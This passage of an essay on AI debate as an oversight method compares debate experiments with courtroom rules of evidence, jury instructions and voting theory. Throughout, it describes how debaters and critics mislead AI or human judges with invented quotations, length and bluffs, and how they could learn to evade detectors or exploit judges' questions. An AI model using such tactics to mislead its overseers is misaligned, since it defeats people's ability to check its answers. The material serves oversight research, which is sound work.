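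Speeches after the critic's opening made little difference. In the pairs where debate helped on programming and logic, judges gave the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This may be because the critic had nothing to gain by deceiving the judge, which left the solver less to correct. In a comment on the later account, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of human debates, objected that the format did not sound like adversarial debate and was closer to a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. Their experiments therefore show how a judge uses honest advice of varying quality, and a critic trained to win might mislead the same judge more often.

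### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the judge could check and how hard the debaters had learned to win.

| Experiment | What the judge could check | How debaters learned to win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | Choosing among drafts | More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate |
| Liu and colleagues | Only consistency within the debate | Screening on six models | Devices helped either side |
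| Kenton and colleagues | The full solution | Long training, with short criticisms | The judge stayed reliable |
| Wells and colleagues | The full solution | Training, with longer criticisms | The judge rejected more correct solutions, but the solver improved |
| Elasky and colleagues | The full solution | No training | A critic helped three of five pairs |

Human judges were right 88% of the time with Khan and colleagues' debates and about 52% with Liu and colleagues'. Verified quotations probably explain part of the gap, but the questions also differed. Khan and colleagues used only questions that everyone with time to read the story answered the same way. Liu and colleagues used detective stories, which are written to mislead, and chose as the wrong answer the innocent suspect readers were most inclined to blame. Their judges were members of the public who read one debate, while Khan and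 colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21. Any of these differences could matter more than the rhetoric.

The opponent's job is easier when the judge can't see all the material, because quoting the right passage can be enough to answer a lie. When the judge already has everything, the opponent has to notice something the judge missed. This explains why debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges only when the critic was better than the judges at spotting errors. People who supervise very capable AI will often have all the material too, and will need a critic that notices what they miss.

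The result can change as training continues. In Kenton and colleagues' single-player runs, accuracy rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training the model to please the judge made it better at mathematics. The improvement Khan and colleagues found is real, but it covers a limited range of skill because their debaters had only a few drafts to choose from. Their judges might have done worse against debaters with long training.

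The two mathematics experiments are harder to reconcile. The best-supported explanation for their different results is speech length, because Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated when it could write as much as it liked but stopped doing so under a word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed each speech up to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. The judge's strength also matters, since a weakened judge fell for even short bluffs. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, which left it little mathematics to learn. Speaking last is not enough to explain why the critic misled Wells and colleagues' judge, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

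In both experiments, the critic had to attack every solution. If the solver is right 75% of the time, the critic argues for the wrong side in three debates out of four, and this share grows as the solver improves. Training therefore gives the critic more practice at attacking correct work than at finding errors. Elasky and colleagues plan to train with a rule that lets the critic agree without penalty, but penalises both players if they agree on a wrong answer. Without an answer key, however, the judge would have to notice the shared mistake with no opponent to point it out.

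## Screening evidence and instructing the judge

The critics that misled AI judges relied on a few recognisable tricks, such as harsh language, invented quotations and sheer length. Courts have long dealt with advocates who use similar tactics, and they protect the fact-finder in two ways. A trial judge can screen the evidence so that misleading material never reaches the jury, which requires someone who can recognise what is misleading. Or the court can admit the material and help jurors handle it, for example by instructing them or letting them ask questions. That help needs to make jurors more sensitive to bad evidence, not just more sceptical of all evidence.

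### Why a court excludes relevant evidence

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. The dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and needless repetition. In notes reprinted with the US Code's *Rule 403* (2010), the committee that proposed the rule explained that courts should sometimes exclude evidence even when nobody doubts its relevance.

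Leaving out a relevant fact can improve a verdict if jurors would greatly overreact to it. Suppose jurors think a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and then learn that he has an old conviction. If old convictions are twice as common among guilty defendants as among innocent ones, the jurors should raise their estimate to 67%. If they react as though such convictions were ten times as common, they will raise it to 91%, which is 24 points too high. Without the evidence, their estimate would be only 17 points too low. But if they treated old convictions as three times as common, they would reach 75%, which is only 8 points too high, so the court should let the evidence in.

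This kind of screening targets errors that competition between advocates cannot fix, such as the coating jury counting every passed test twice. Excluding evidence that jurors overvalue removes a party's incentive to supply more of it. But someone must first find out which evidence jurors overvalue, and by how much.

### Whether trial judges can recognise bad science

The *Daubert* decision of 1993 set a separate test for scientific evidence. According to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the factors that the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider include whether the expert's theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The judge has to assess the expert's method, not the conclusion. In principle this suits a screener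 with little scientific expertise, who can ask whether a study could have shown that a chemical doesn't cause cancer without knowing whether it does.

Many trial judges did not understand the questions. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4% clearly understood what an error rate is. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, perhaps because it let them rely on what scientists think instead of examining the method.

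In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff asked trial judges whether they would admit an expert's evidence, varying whether the research behind it was sound and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Seventeen per cent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither soundness nor publication affected their decisions. If judges screened 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones in this way, they would admit about 17 of each. This would keep out most of the flawed studies, but half of the studies the jury heard would still be flawed.

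Trial judges with scientific training thought better of sound research, and worse of a study with a confound, than those without it. But training made no difference when the study had no control group or when the experimenter might have been biased. Trial judges' decisions to admit evidence were also related to how well they thought jurors could evaluate science, and how well they expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose its flaws. A trial judge who admits doubtful science because the other side can attack it is relying on safeguards that often failed to help mock jurors.

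More recent results on forensic evidence are somewhat better. CSAFE (2025) summarised a survey in which trial judges rated DNA as the most reliable kind of forensic evidence, and bite marks and shoeprints as the least. The judges underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence. The survey did not test whether they excluded the right evidence, so training may have taught them to recognise bad evidence or only made them stricter with all evidence.

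### Telling people to ignore what they have heard

Jurors sometimes hear inadmissible evidence before anyone can stop it, for instance when a witness blurts it out. The trial judge then usually tells them to decide the case as if they had never heard it. Sklansky (2013) describes this instruction to disregard as a familiar feature of American trials.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the trial judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Evidence gained influence when one side objected to it and the trial judge then allowed it, so an unsuccessful objection can hurt the side that makes it.

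Trial judges, despite their training and experience, do not always ignore inadmissible information. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave trial judges written cases with and without a piece of inadmissible information. The information influenced their decisions in five of the seven cases. For example, they awarded different damages depending on how much a party had demanded in settlement talks, which by law they had to disregard. The information had an effect even when the judges had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

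In one of the two exceptions, a masked man had robbed a shop, and the police arrested someone whose car and clothes roughly matched the description. Some of the trial judges also read that he had twice asked for a lawyer, that the police had kept questioning him, and that he had then written a confession containing a detail the police had not told him. All but one of these judges ruled the confession inadmissible. Of the 53 who excluded it, 11 (21%) convicted him, compared with 9 of the 51 (18%) who had not read about a confession. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, though probably not one of thirty.

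Wistrich and colleagues were unsure how the trial judges had managed this. The judges may have believed the confession and demanded stronger proof to make up for it. A higher court was also likely to review the decisions in the two exceptions, which may have made the trial judges more careful.

Research in psychology suggests several reasons why ignoring information is hard:

- Jurors may not want to ignore evidence that they think shows the truth, and may resent being told to. In a University of Chicago project in the 1950s, mock jurors who learned that a defendant had insurance awarded more money when the trial judge told them to disregard it than when nobody objected.
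- Trying not to think about something keeps it in mind. Students whom researchers told not to think of a white bear still thought of one more than once a minute.
- Information changes how people understand everything else they hear. In one experiment, researchers told students that they were good or bad at spotting genuine suicide notes, and later admitted that the scores were fake. The students still expected to do well or badly on a real test, partly because they had already thought of reasons for their scores.

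A confession's effect on how jurors view the other evidence is the hardest effect for an instruction to overcome, because a juror can sincerely set aside the confession and still keep the suspicions it created.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve on the standard instruction with four measures. The case was a bar shooting, and jurors learned of the defendant's old conviction. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. The judge then explained why the conviction was inadmissible, and the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned it because its case was weak.

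In the second of two experiments, with 624 people, the odds of a conviction were about 1.5 times as high with the standard instruction as with the package. This difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. More importantly, the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was little for the package to correct. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than even those who never heard about the old conviction, although that difference may be due to chance. The package may have worked as an extra argument for the defence, because it included the claim that the prosecution's case was weak.

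### Teaching jurors about eyewitnesses

Other instructions tell jurors how to weigh evidence they are allowed to use. After the 2011 decision in *Henderson*, New Jersey's courts wrote detailed instructions on eyewitnesses, based on decades of psychological research. These Henderson instructions came into use in 2012. The trial judge explains that memory does not work like a video recording, that a witness's confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy, and that an officer who knows which person in a line-up is the suspect can reveal this to the witness.

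*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instructions on 335 people, who watched a 35-minute video of a murder trial. In one version, the police ran the identification well. The officer did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might be absent, and showed eight photographs. In the other, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, showed five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. These differences matched the instructions closely. For example, the instructions called for at least six photographs, so jurors who followed them had a specific reason to distrust the weaker identification.

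The instructions cut convictions by more than half, but equally for both identifications. The table compares this result with two earlier experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. One tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a shorter warning that American courts have used since the 1970s. The other tested a 24-slide presentation on what makes eyewitnesses reliable.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Convicted on a strong identification | Convicted on a weak identification | Gap |
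|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No eyewitness instruction | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Greene | *Telfaire* instruction | 7% | 3% | 4 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Brief standard instruction | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Henderson instructions | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% | About 0 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slide presentation | 55% | 16% | 39 points |

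In Greene's experiment, the *Telfaire* instruction did harm by making jurors distrust both strong and weak identifications, which they had distinguished quite well without it. The slides, by contrast, raised convictions when the identification was strong and lowered them when it was weak. A study that tested only weak identifications would have found that both the Henderson instructions and the slides worked.

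A court also cannot find out whether instructions worked by asking jurors whether they understood them. Papailiou and colleagues' jurors rated their understanding at about 5.5 out of 6. A different instruction, tested in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, warned mock jurors about misinformation. Only 6.5% of them mentioned the warning when they summarised what the trial judge had said, and a quarter did not remember it when asked directly.

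Other tests of the Henderson instructions were no more encouraging. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the instructions made 468 mock jurors more sceptical of the identification in general. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) tested several versions on 452 people and found that none affected verdicts. Jurors in that experiment already convicted less often when the police had run the identification badly, but with or without instructions, they did not take account of how well the witness could see the crime. An expert witness lowered convictions whatever the quality of the evidence, which fits older research. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that experts on eyewitness memory made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies before 1995, but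 made them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence in only 2 of the 8 that could measure this.

Revising the Henderson instruction seems to have helped. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, found that a revised version made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness had seen the crime, while the original had no effect. Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*, explains that the revision borrowed from the slide presentation. The revision was shorter, was general instead of tailored to the case, and prompted jurors to think about how each factor affects accuracy. The original told jurors what to consider, but a juror who knows that distance matters may still not know what to conclude from a particular distance.

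One successful revision and one successful set of slides are limited evidence, and the slides were shown to undergraduates who read a short summary of a case. Still, both results suggest that a judge of AI debates needs to know how a sign of unreliability should change a decision. A general warning that debaters may mislead would probably resemble the *Telfaire* instruction and lower the judge's trust in the honest debater too.

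### Notes, questions and checklists

Courts can also change how jurors take part in a trial. Heuer and Penrod tested two such changes in real courts by randomly deciding which juries could take notes and which could question witnesses. *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988) describes their first experiment, which covered 67 trials in Wisconsin. *Trial Complexity* (1994) describes a second, with 160 trials and 103 judges in state and federal courts. Jurors, lawyers and judges filled in questionnaires afterwards.

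The feared harms did not appear. Note-takers did not dominate discussions, their notes were accurate, and neither change favoured one side. The benefits were also small. *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), Heuer and Penrod's summary of both experiments, reported that notes did not improve jurors' memory of the evidence. Questions helped jurors understand the evidence and settled some of their doubts, but did not help uncover the truth. Neither experiment could directly measure the accuracy of verdicts.

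Laboratory studies have found stronger support for note-taking. Lorek and colleagues (2019) concluded from mock trials that it helps people remember the evidence. The benefit seems to come from the act of writing, because mock jurors who could review their notes did not remember significantly more than those who could not. If so, a person judging an AI debate might gain from taking notes even with a complete transcript on screen.

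Letting judges ask questions creates a risk in AI debate that it doesn't create in court. Heuer and Penrod found that jurors' questions gave lawyers feedback on how the jury saw the trial. A lawyer can use that feedback only until the verdict, but a debater in training could learn from thousands of questions what judges tend to misunderstand. This would help an honest debater explain itself better, but it would also help a dishonest one choose its next false argument.

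In the second field experiment, jurors benefited more from special verdict forms than from trial judges' comments or summaries of the evidence. These forms make jurors answer specific questions of fact instead of giving only an overall verdict. Similarly, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich suggested in 2007 that trial judges use checklists and scripts to slow down decisions they would otherwise make by intuition. They gave the example of a skin doctor who recognises a growth at a glance, then goes through a mental list of its features in case the first impression was wrong. They thought trial judges needed such a check because judges seldom find out whether their decisions were right, and so cannot train their intuition. For the same reason, they wanted trial judges to write out their reasons more often, although they acknowledged that research on the benefits of doing so is mixed.

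A checklist for an AI debate might require the judge to check each quotation, decide whether the opponent answered the main argument, and identify which claim would change the verdict if it were false. This could help a judge who is tempted to decide on style. However, debaters can learn to satisfy a fixed list. If the list includes "did the debater give a specific example?", training will reward specific examples, whether or not they are true. Items that the judge can verify, such as the accuracy of a quotation, are harder to exploit.

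### Rules of evidence for AI debate

The forum post that compared AI debate with evidence law suggested two ways to use the legal rules. Developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove such arguments before the judge sees the debate.

Training needs a detector that lowers the debater's reward for forbidden arguments, and the debater could learn to evade the detector while still making those arguments. For example, if developers penalise insults, it may learn to write calmly that its opponent "has perhaps not had time to check". A mediator could miss the same remark, but would not teach the debater to disguise it unless the debater's reward depended on what the mediator removed. The reward does depend on this if it is set by the judge's verdict, because an argument that gets past the mediator may help the debater win. Training and mediation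 may therefore differ less than they seem to.

The reader who doubted that the rules of evidence had evolved towards truth also objected that the people who made them could be mistaken about which evidence misleads. The post's author replied that truth is the stated aim of the rules. The relevance requirement is very easy to meet, most exceptions make sense as allowances for people's imperfect reasoning, and the legal system serves its other goals mainly by other means, such as time limits for bringing a case. The author accepted that privileges, such as the one protecting conversations between lawyer and client, are real exceptions, but pointed out that courts interpret them narrowly.

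The reply answers the worry about purpose fairly well. Wistrich and colleagues make the same distinction between rules that exclude evidence to make verdicts more accurate, such as Rule 403, and rules that exclude it for other reasons, such as privileges. A developer could adopt only the first kind.

The objection about mistakes is stronger. Courts rarely learn the truth about a case, so experience may not correct a bad rule. The Supreme Court's endorsement of confident eyewitnesses lasted for decades, and courts have kept their faith in instructions to disregard evidence for even longer. Sandberg and colleagues list six states where courts rejected appeals about such instructions in 2023 alone. The rules of evidence are therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as proven protections. Developers can test each idea by running debates on questions with known answers, with and without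 the rule, and checking whether the rule reduces the judge's acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones.

### Who would do the screening

A simple program can apply some screening rules, such as checking whether a quotation appears in a text, counting words, or removing a debater's claims about its own expertise. But deciding whether an argument is misleading can be as hard as deciding who is right. A weak screener would then have the same problem as the trial judges who could not tell sound research from flawed research. If people had a more capable AI they could trust to spot misleading arguments, they could probably just ask it for the answer.

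Even a fairly accurate screener may help the wrong side. Suppose it makes the wrong decision about one argument in ten, and its mistakes are independent. The honest debater has one decisive argument, and the dishonest debater has ten misleading ones, any of which would fool the judge. The screener will remove the decisive argument in 10% of debates and let through at least one misleading argument in 65% of them. The dishonest debater can also object to the decisive argument and hope that the screener agrees. Limiting how many arguments each side may submit would let fewer misleading arguments through, and making the debaters argue over each objection before a separate judge might make bad objections less likely to succeed.

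The judge should not also screen the evidence, for the same reason Wistrich and colleagues give for separating the two jobs in court. They recommended that one trial judge handle settlement talks and disputes about evidence while another decides the case, and they saw protecting the fact-finder as an argument for juries. They also thought clear rules had an advantage over flexible standards such as Rule 403. That advantage may be even larger for a weak screener, because applying a clear rule requires less judgment.

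In AI debate, a developer can give the judge a fresh transcript without the excluded material, whereas a court can't make a juror unhear a confession. The AI judge then has nothing to disregard, and a failed objection can't draw attention to the evidence it challenged, because the judge never sees the objection. A human judge can have the same protection by reading the debate only after the screener has finished.

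The editing has to be thorough, because a judge who sees the opponent's reply to a deleted false quotation can guess much of what is missing. Deleting the reply too may remove something else the judge needs, so it might be better to resume the debate from just before the excluded argument, using saved copies of the debaters that have not seen it.

A developer can also measure whether the excluded material affected the verdict, by having an AI judge decide the same debate many times with the material and many times without it. Repetition is necessary because AI judges sometimes change their verdicts for no good reason, as they did when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties. Appeal courts have to guess at the effect of such material. In Arizona, for instance, they must estimate the probability that improper remarks influenced the jurors.

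### Limits on time and length

Rule 403 lists undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition among its dangers, so a trial judge can stop an advocate from calling ten witnesses to say the same thing. Length deserves similar attention in AI debate. Wordy arguments may have swayed the human judges in Liu and colleagues' debates, and the critic in one training study won almost every debate until the researchers imposed a word limit.

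A word limit is the easiest safeguard to enforce because the screener only has to count words, but the screener can't tell padding from explanation by counting. Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude the tenth witness on a minor point and still give an expert two hours to explain a difficult one, but it takes someone who understands the case to tell which testimony is needed.

A strict word limit can also favour the side that makes more accusations. Suppose each speech is limited to 150 words. A dishonest critic can make ten false objections of 15 words each. If the honest debater needs 50 words to answer each objection, it can answer only three, and the judge may treat the other seven as conceded. Without a limit, the honest debater could answer all ten in 500 words, but the critic could also use 500 words to raise more than thirty objections.

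Limiting the number of claims might work better than limiting words alone. If the critic could raise only three objections, the honest debater could answer them all within its 150 words. Debaters would try to pack several claims into one sentence, so someone would have to decide what counts as a single claim, which is harder than counting words. Debaters could also explain disputed points at length in a separate record, and the judge would see only the passages that one of them quotes, as in the proposal for questioning saved copies.

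Developers could choose a limit by testing several on questions with known answers and keeping the one that makes judges most accurate. But those questions will tend to be easier than the ones people need debate for, and errors in arguments about them will probably take fewer words to explain. A limit that works well in the tests may therefore be too short for an honest debater to explain an error on a harder question.

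## Juries, voting and deliberation

Screening, instructions and word limits are meant to protect a single judge from misleading arguments. Courts also rely on juries, which traditionally have twelve members. The jurors hear the same case and then discuss it, so some of them may catch what others miss. An AI debate could have a jury too, made up of people, AI models or both. Whether this would help depends mostly on how often the jurors make the same mistakes.

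### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet studied voting juries in the late 18th century. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) describe his result in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*. If people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

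| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If a skilled false argument leaves each juror with only a 40% chance of being right, a larger jury is more likely to get the answer wrong.

Equal votes also waste information when some voters are more accurate than others. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five experts, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, less often than the best expert alone. The best method gives each expert a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expert's accuracy. The weights are 0.41 for each of the first three, 0.85 for the fourth and 2.2 for the fifth, so the fifth expert outvotes the other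 four combined.

The weights don't have to be exact. In the same example, a chair who is right only 60% of the time could rate the experts by how often they agree with the chair. Abramowitz and colleagues calculate that the resulting vote would be right 89.8% of the time, almost as often as with perfect weights. A developer might rate the judges of AI debates this way without an answer key. But the method assumes everyone's mistakes are independent. If the chair and some of the experts share a bias, the chair will give extra weight to the experts who have it.

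### When jurors make the same mistakes

Jurors who hear the same confident witness, or read the same fluent debater, will often go wrong together. Suppose that in half of all cases every juror follows the same cue, which is right 60% of the time, and that in the other half they decide independently with the same accuracy. A jury of seven voting by majority is then right in 65.5% of cases, compared with 71.0% if the jurors always decided independently. Even an enormous jury could not exceed 80%. If the jurors always followed the same cue, a jury of any size would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single juror.

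*SLMJury*, a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how sharing mistakes reduces the benefit of a larger panel. If *K* judges each have an error rate of ε, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is divided by *K*. If ρ is 0.5, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent judges would.

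AI judges seem to be well into this range. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone, and cost three times as much to run. When the judges debated the verdict among themselves, the group never did better than its strongest member.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined shared errors more directly. A judge model called Jev confidently disagreed with the answer labeled correct on 83 items. A jury of three language models, taking the middle verdict, gave the same answer as Jev on 82 of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, in which case the judges share fewer errors than these figures suggest. Still, none of the juries in the study clearly beat the best single judge on any set of questions.

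### What agreement says about court accuracy

Shared errors also make it hard to tell how accurate real juries are. Since nobody knows the truth in most cases, Spencer (2007) estimated jury accuracy from how often the jury agrees with the trial judge. This method requires an assumption about how often both are wrong.

Suppose they agree in 70 cases out of 100, close to the rate in the Los Angeles, Phoenix, Bronx and Washington trials. In the other 30 cases, exactly one of them is right, so those cases add an average of 15 correct verdicts each. In the 70 where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong in *w* cases, their average accuracy is:

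(70 − *w*) + 15 = 85 − *w* per cent

If the trial judge and the jury are equally accurate and their errors are independent, *w* is about 3 and each is right about 82% of the time. But they hear the same witnesses and lawyers. If a mistaken eyewitness or an invalid blood test misleads both of them in 15 cases out of 100, their average accuracy is 70%, and they still agree just as often. The agreement rate therefore sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no useful lower limit. The same is true of the agreement rate between two AI judges.

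Gross and colleagues (2014) instead estimated how many defendants sentenced to death in the United States were falsely convicted. This avoids the assumption about shared errors, because an exoneration can reveal a mistake that both the trial judge and the jury made. But a rate of false convictions leaves out wrongful acquittals. If 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a jury convicts 60 of the guilty and 3 of the innocent, fewer than 5% of its convictions are false, but it has decided 23 of the 100 cases wrongly. A low rate of false convictions is therefore compatible with the lower estimates of accuracy that shared errors allow.

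### What discussion adds

A vote uses only each juror's conclusion, whereas discussion also lets jurors share what they remember. If each of twelve jurors has a 30% chance of remembering some detail, at least one will remember it in 99% of juries. But if each also has a 10% chance of remembering it wrongly, at least one will do so in 72% of juries, and the others have to decide whom to believe. Most mock jurors reportedly failed to mention a warning, which suggests that telling jurors about this risk may not help much.

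Judges of an AI debate can reread the transcript, so they need each other's memories less. Another judge might help more by pointing out what they missed. In the human debates about hidden stories, judges sometimes went wrong because they missed a clear argument.

The risk is that jurors give way to whichever view has more support at the start. Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with a majority on a jury's first vote nearly always won. This isn't necessarily a fault. If jurors are independent and each is right 60% of the time, an eight to four split makes the majority's answer about five times as likely to be right as the minority's, because (0.6/0.4)⁴ is about 5. The four would then have good reason to change their minds, but not if the same misleading argument had persuaded all eight, because those votes would not be independent.

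Discussion has had fairly positive results in studies of other groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that even one minute of discussion in small groups improved their combined answers. Becker and colleagues (2019) found that people became more accurate and less polarised on political questions when they could influence one another. Baccini and colleagues (2023) concluded that the effect of people's bias towards their own side depends on how strong it is, and that small groups are more likely to find the truth than large ones. But much of the research on crowds involves estimating numbers, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In a debate with two answers, jurors who are wrong all vote for the same answer.

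### An experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion in AI debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each pair belonged to a broader true or false belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also accept the false statement that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market.

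Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The debater with the false statement had to stay consistent with the broader false belief. In the supersonic debate, it argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage over the human judges was their knowledge and skill.

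Each of the 507 people judged one debate or consultancy, and about half held the wrong broader belief at the start. They chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate or consultancy.

| What people did | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
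| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then talked with other judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Of these changes, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In that group of 92 people, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 moved to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, although they were no more accurate.

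The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The people in the two discussion groups read the same kind of debate before they talked, and gained 11 and 4 points from it. Across all three groups, the share of judges who were right rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% afterwards, a gain of about ten points. Debate corrected 58 people and misled 25, which is still good evidence that it helped.

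Much of the benefit went to people who started with the wrong broader belief. In the group that only read a debate, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, while that of the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the opposite pattern with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Accuracy rose by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptical ones. People presumably hold stronger views about a pandemic they have lived through than about mirror-image molecules, so the results may differ because wrong guesses are easier to correct than convictions.

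### Votes and confident verdicts

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues simulated votes by forming 72 groups of three judges who had read about the same subject. With a simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, they were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after, the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people.

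Most of that improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the pooled experiments were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. Condorcet's formula predicts 62.8% for a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy, almost exactly what the groups achieved. The rise looks larger for groups than for individuals because individual judges were right less than half the time before the debate, so voting lowered accuracy then and raised it afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final score by only two groups out of 72, which could easily be chance.

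Group discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four judges discussed the case for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Of the 127 judges, 6 moved to the right answer during the discussion and 7 moved away from it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, gained about three points, which could also have been due to chance.

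A developer could also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. In the pooled data from the debate and human discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75.0% of those with at least 85. The threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. About 56% of the discarded verdicts were therefore right, which is little better than guessing, so discarding them would probably not lose much useful feedback for training.

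But judges' confidence may stop being informative once debaters train against it. The consultants raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, and the most confident judges of the detective-story debates were right less than half the time. If only confident verdicts counted, a debater with a false answer would benefit from making judges either certain of that answer or too unsure for their verdicts to count. Questions that leave honest judges unsure would also drop out of training, and these may be the ones where the model most needs feedback.

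*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists confidence weighting, pooled votes and discussion among its open questions. It also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This might work better than trusting everyone's stated confidence, because the optimal weights in Condorcet's model depend on how often each voter is right, which the voter may not know.

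### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models. Most of the models already knew many of the facts, so a debate could add less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of Google's small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All of these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant.

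The smaller models' verdicts depended heavily on which side they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Meta's Llama model had a similar gap, at 83.3% and 42.4%. Adding more such models to a jury would not remove the preference for the first speaker, because they would all share it. Showing half of the jurors each order might offset it, because the preference would then push their votes in opposite directions.

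The researchers instructed some judges on each panel to hold the true broader belief and the others to hold the false one, and one side always had one more judge than the other. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models from three companies, and each judge had an invented background, such as a religion and a political party.

| Panel | Judges right after the debate | Judges right after discussion |
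|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 50.9% | 48.1% |
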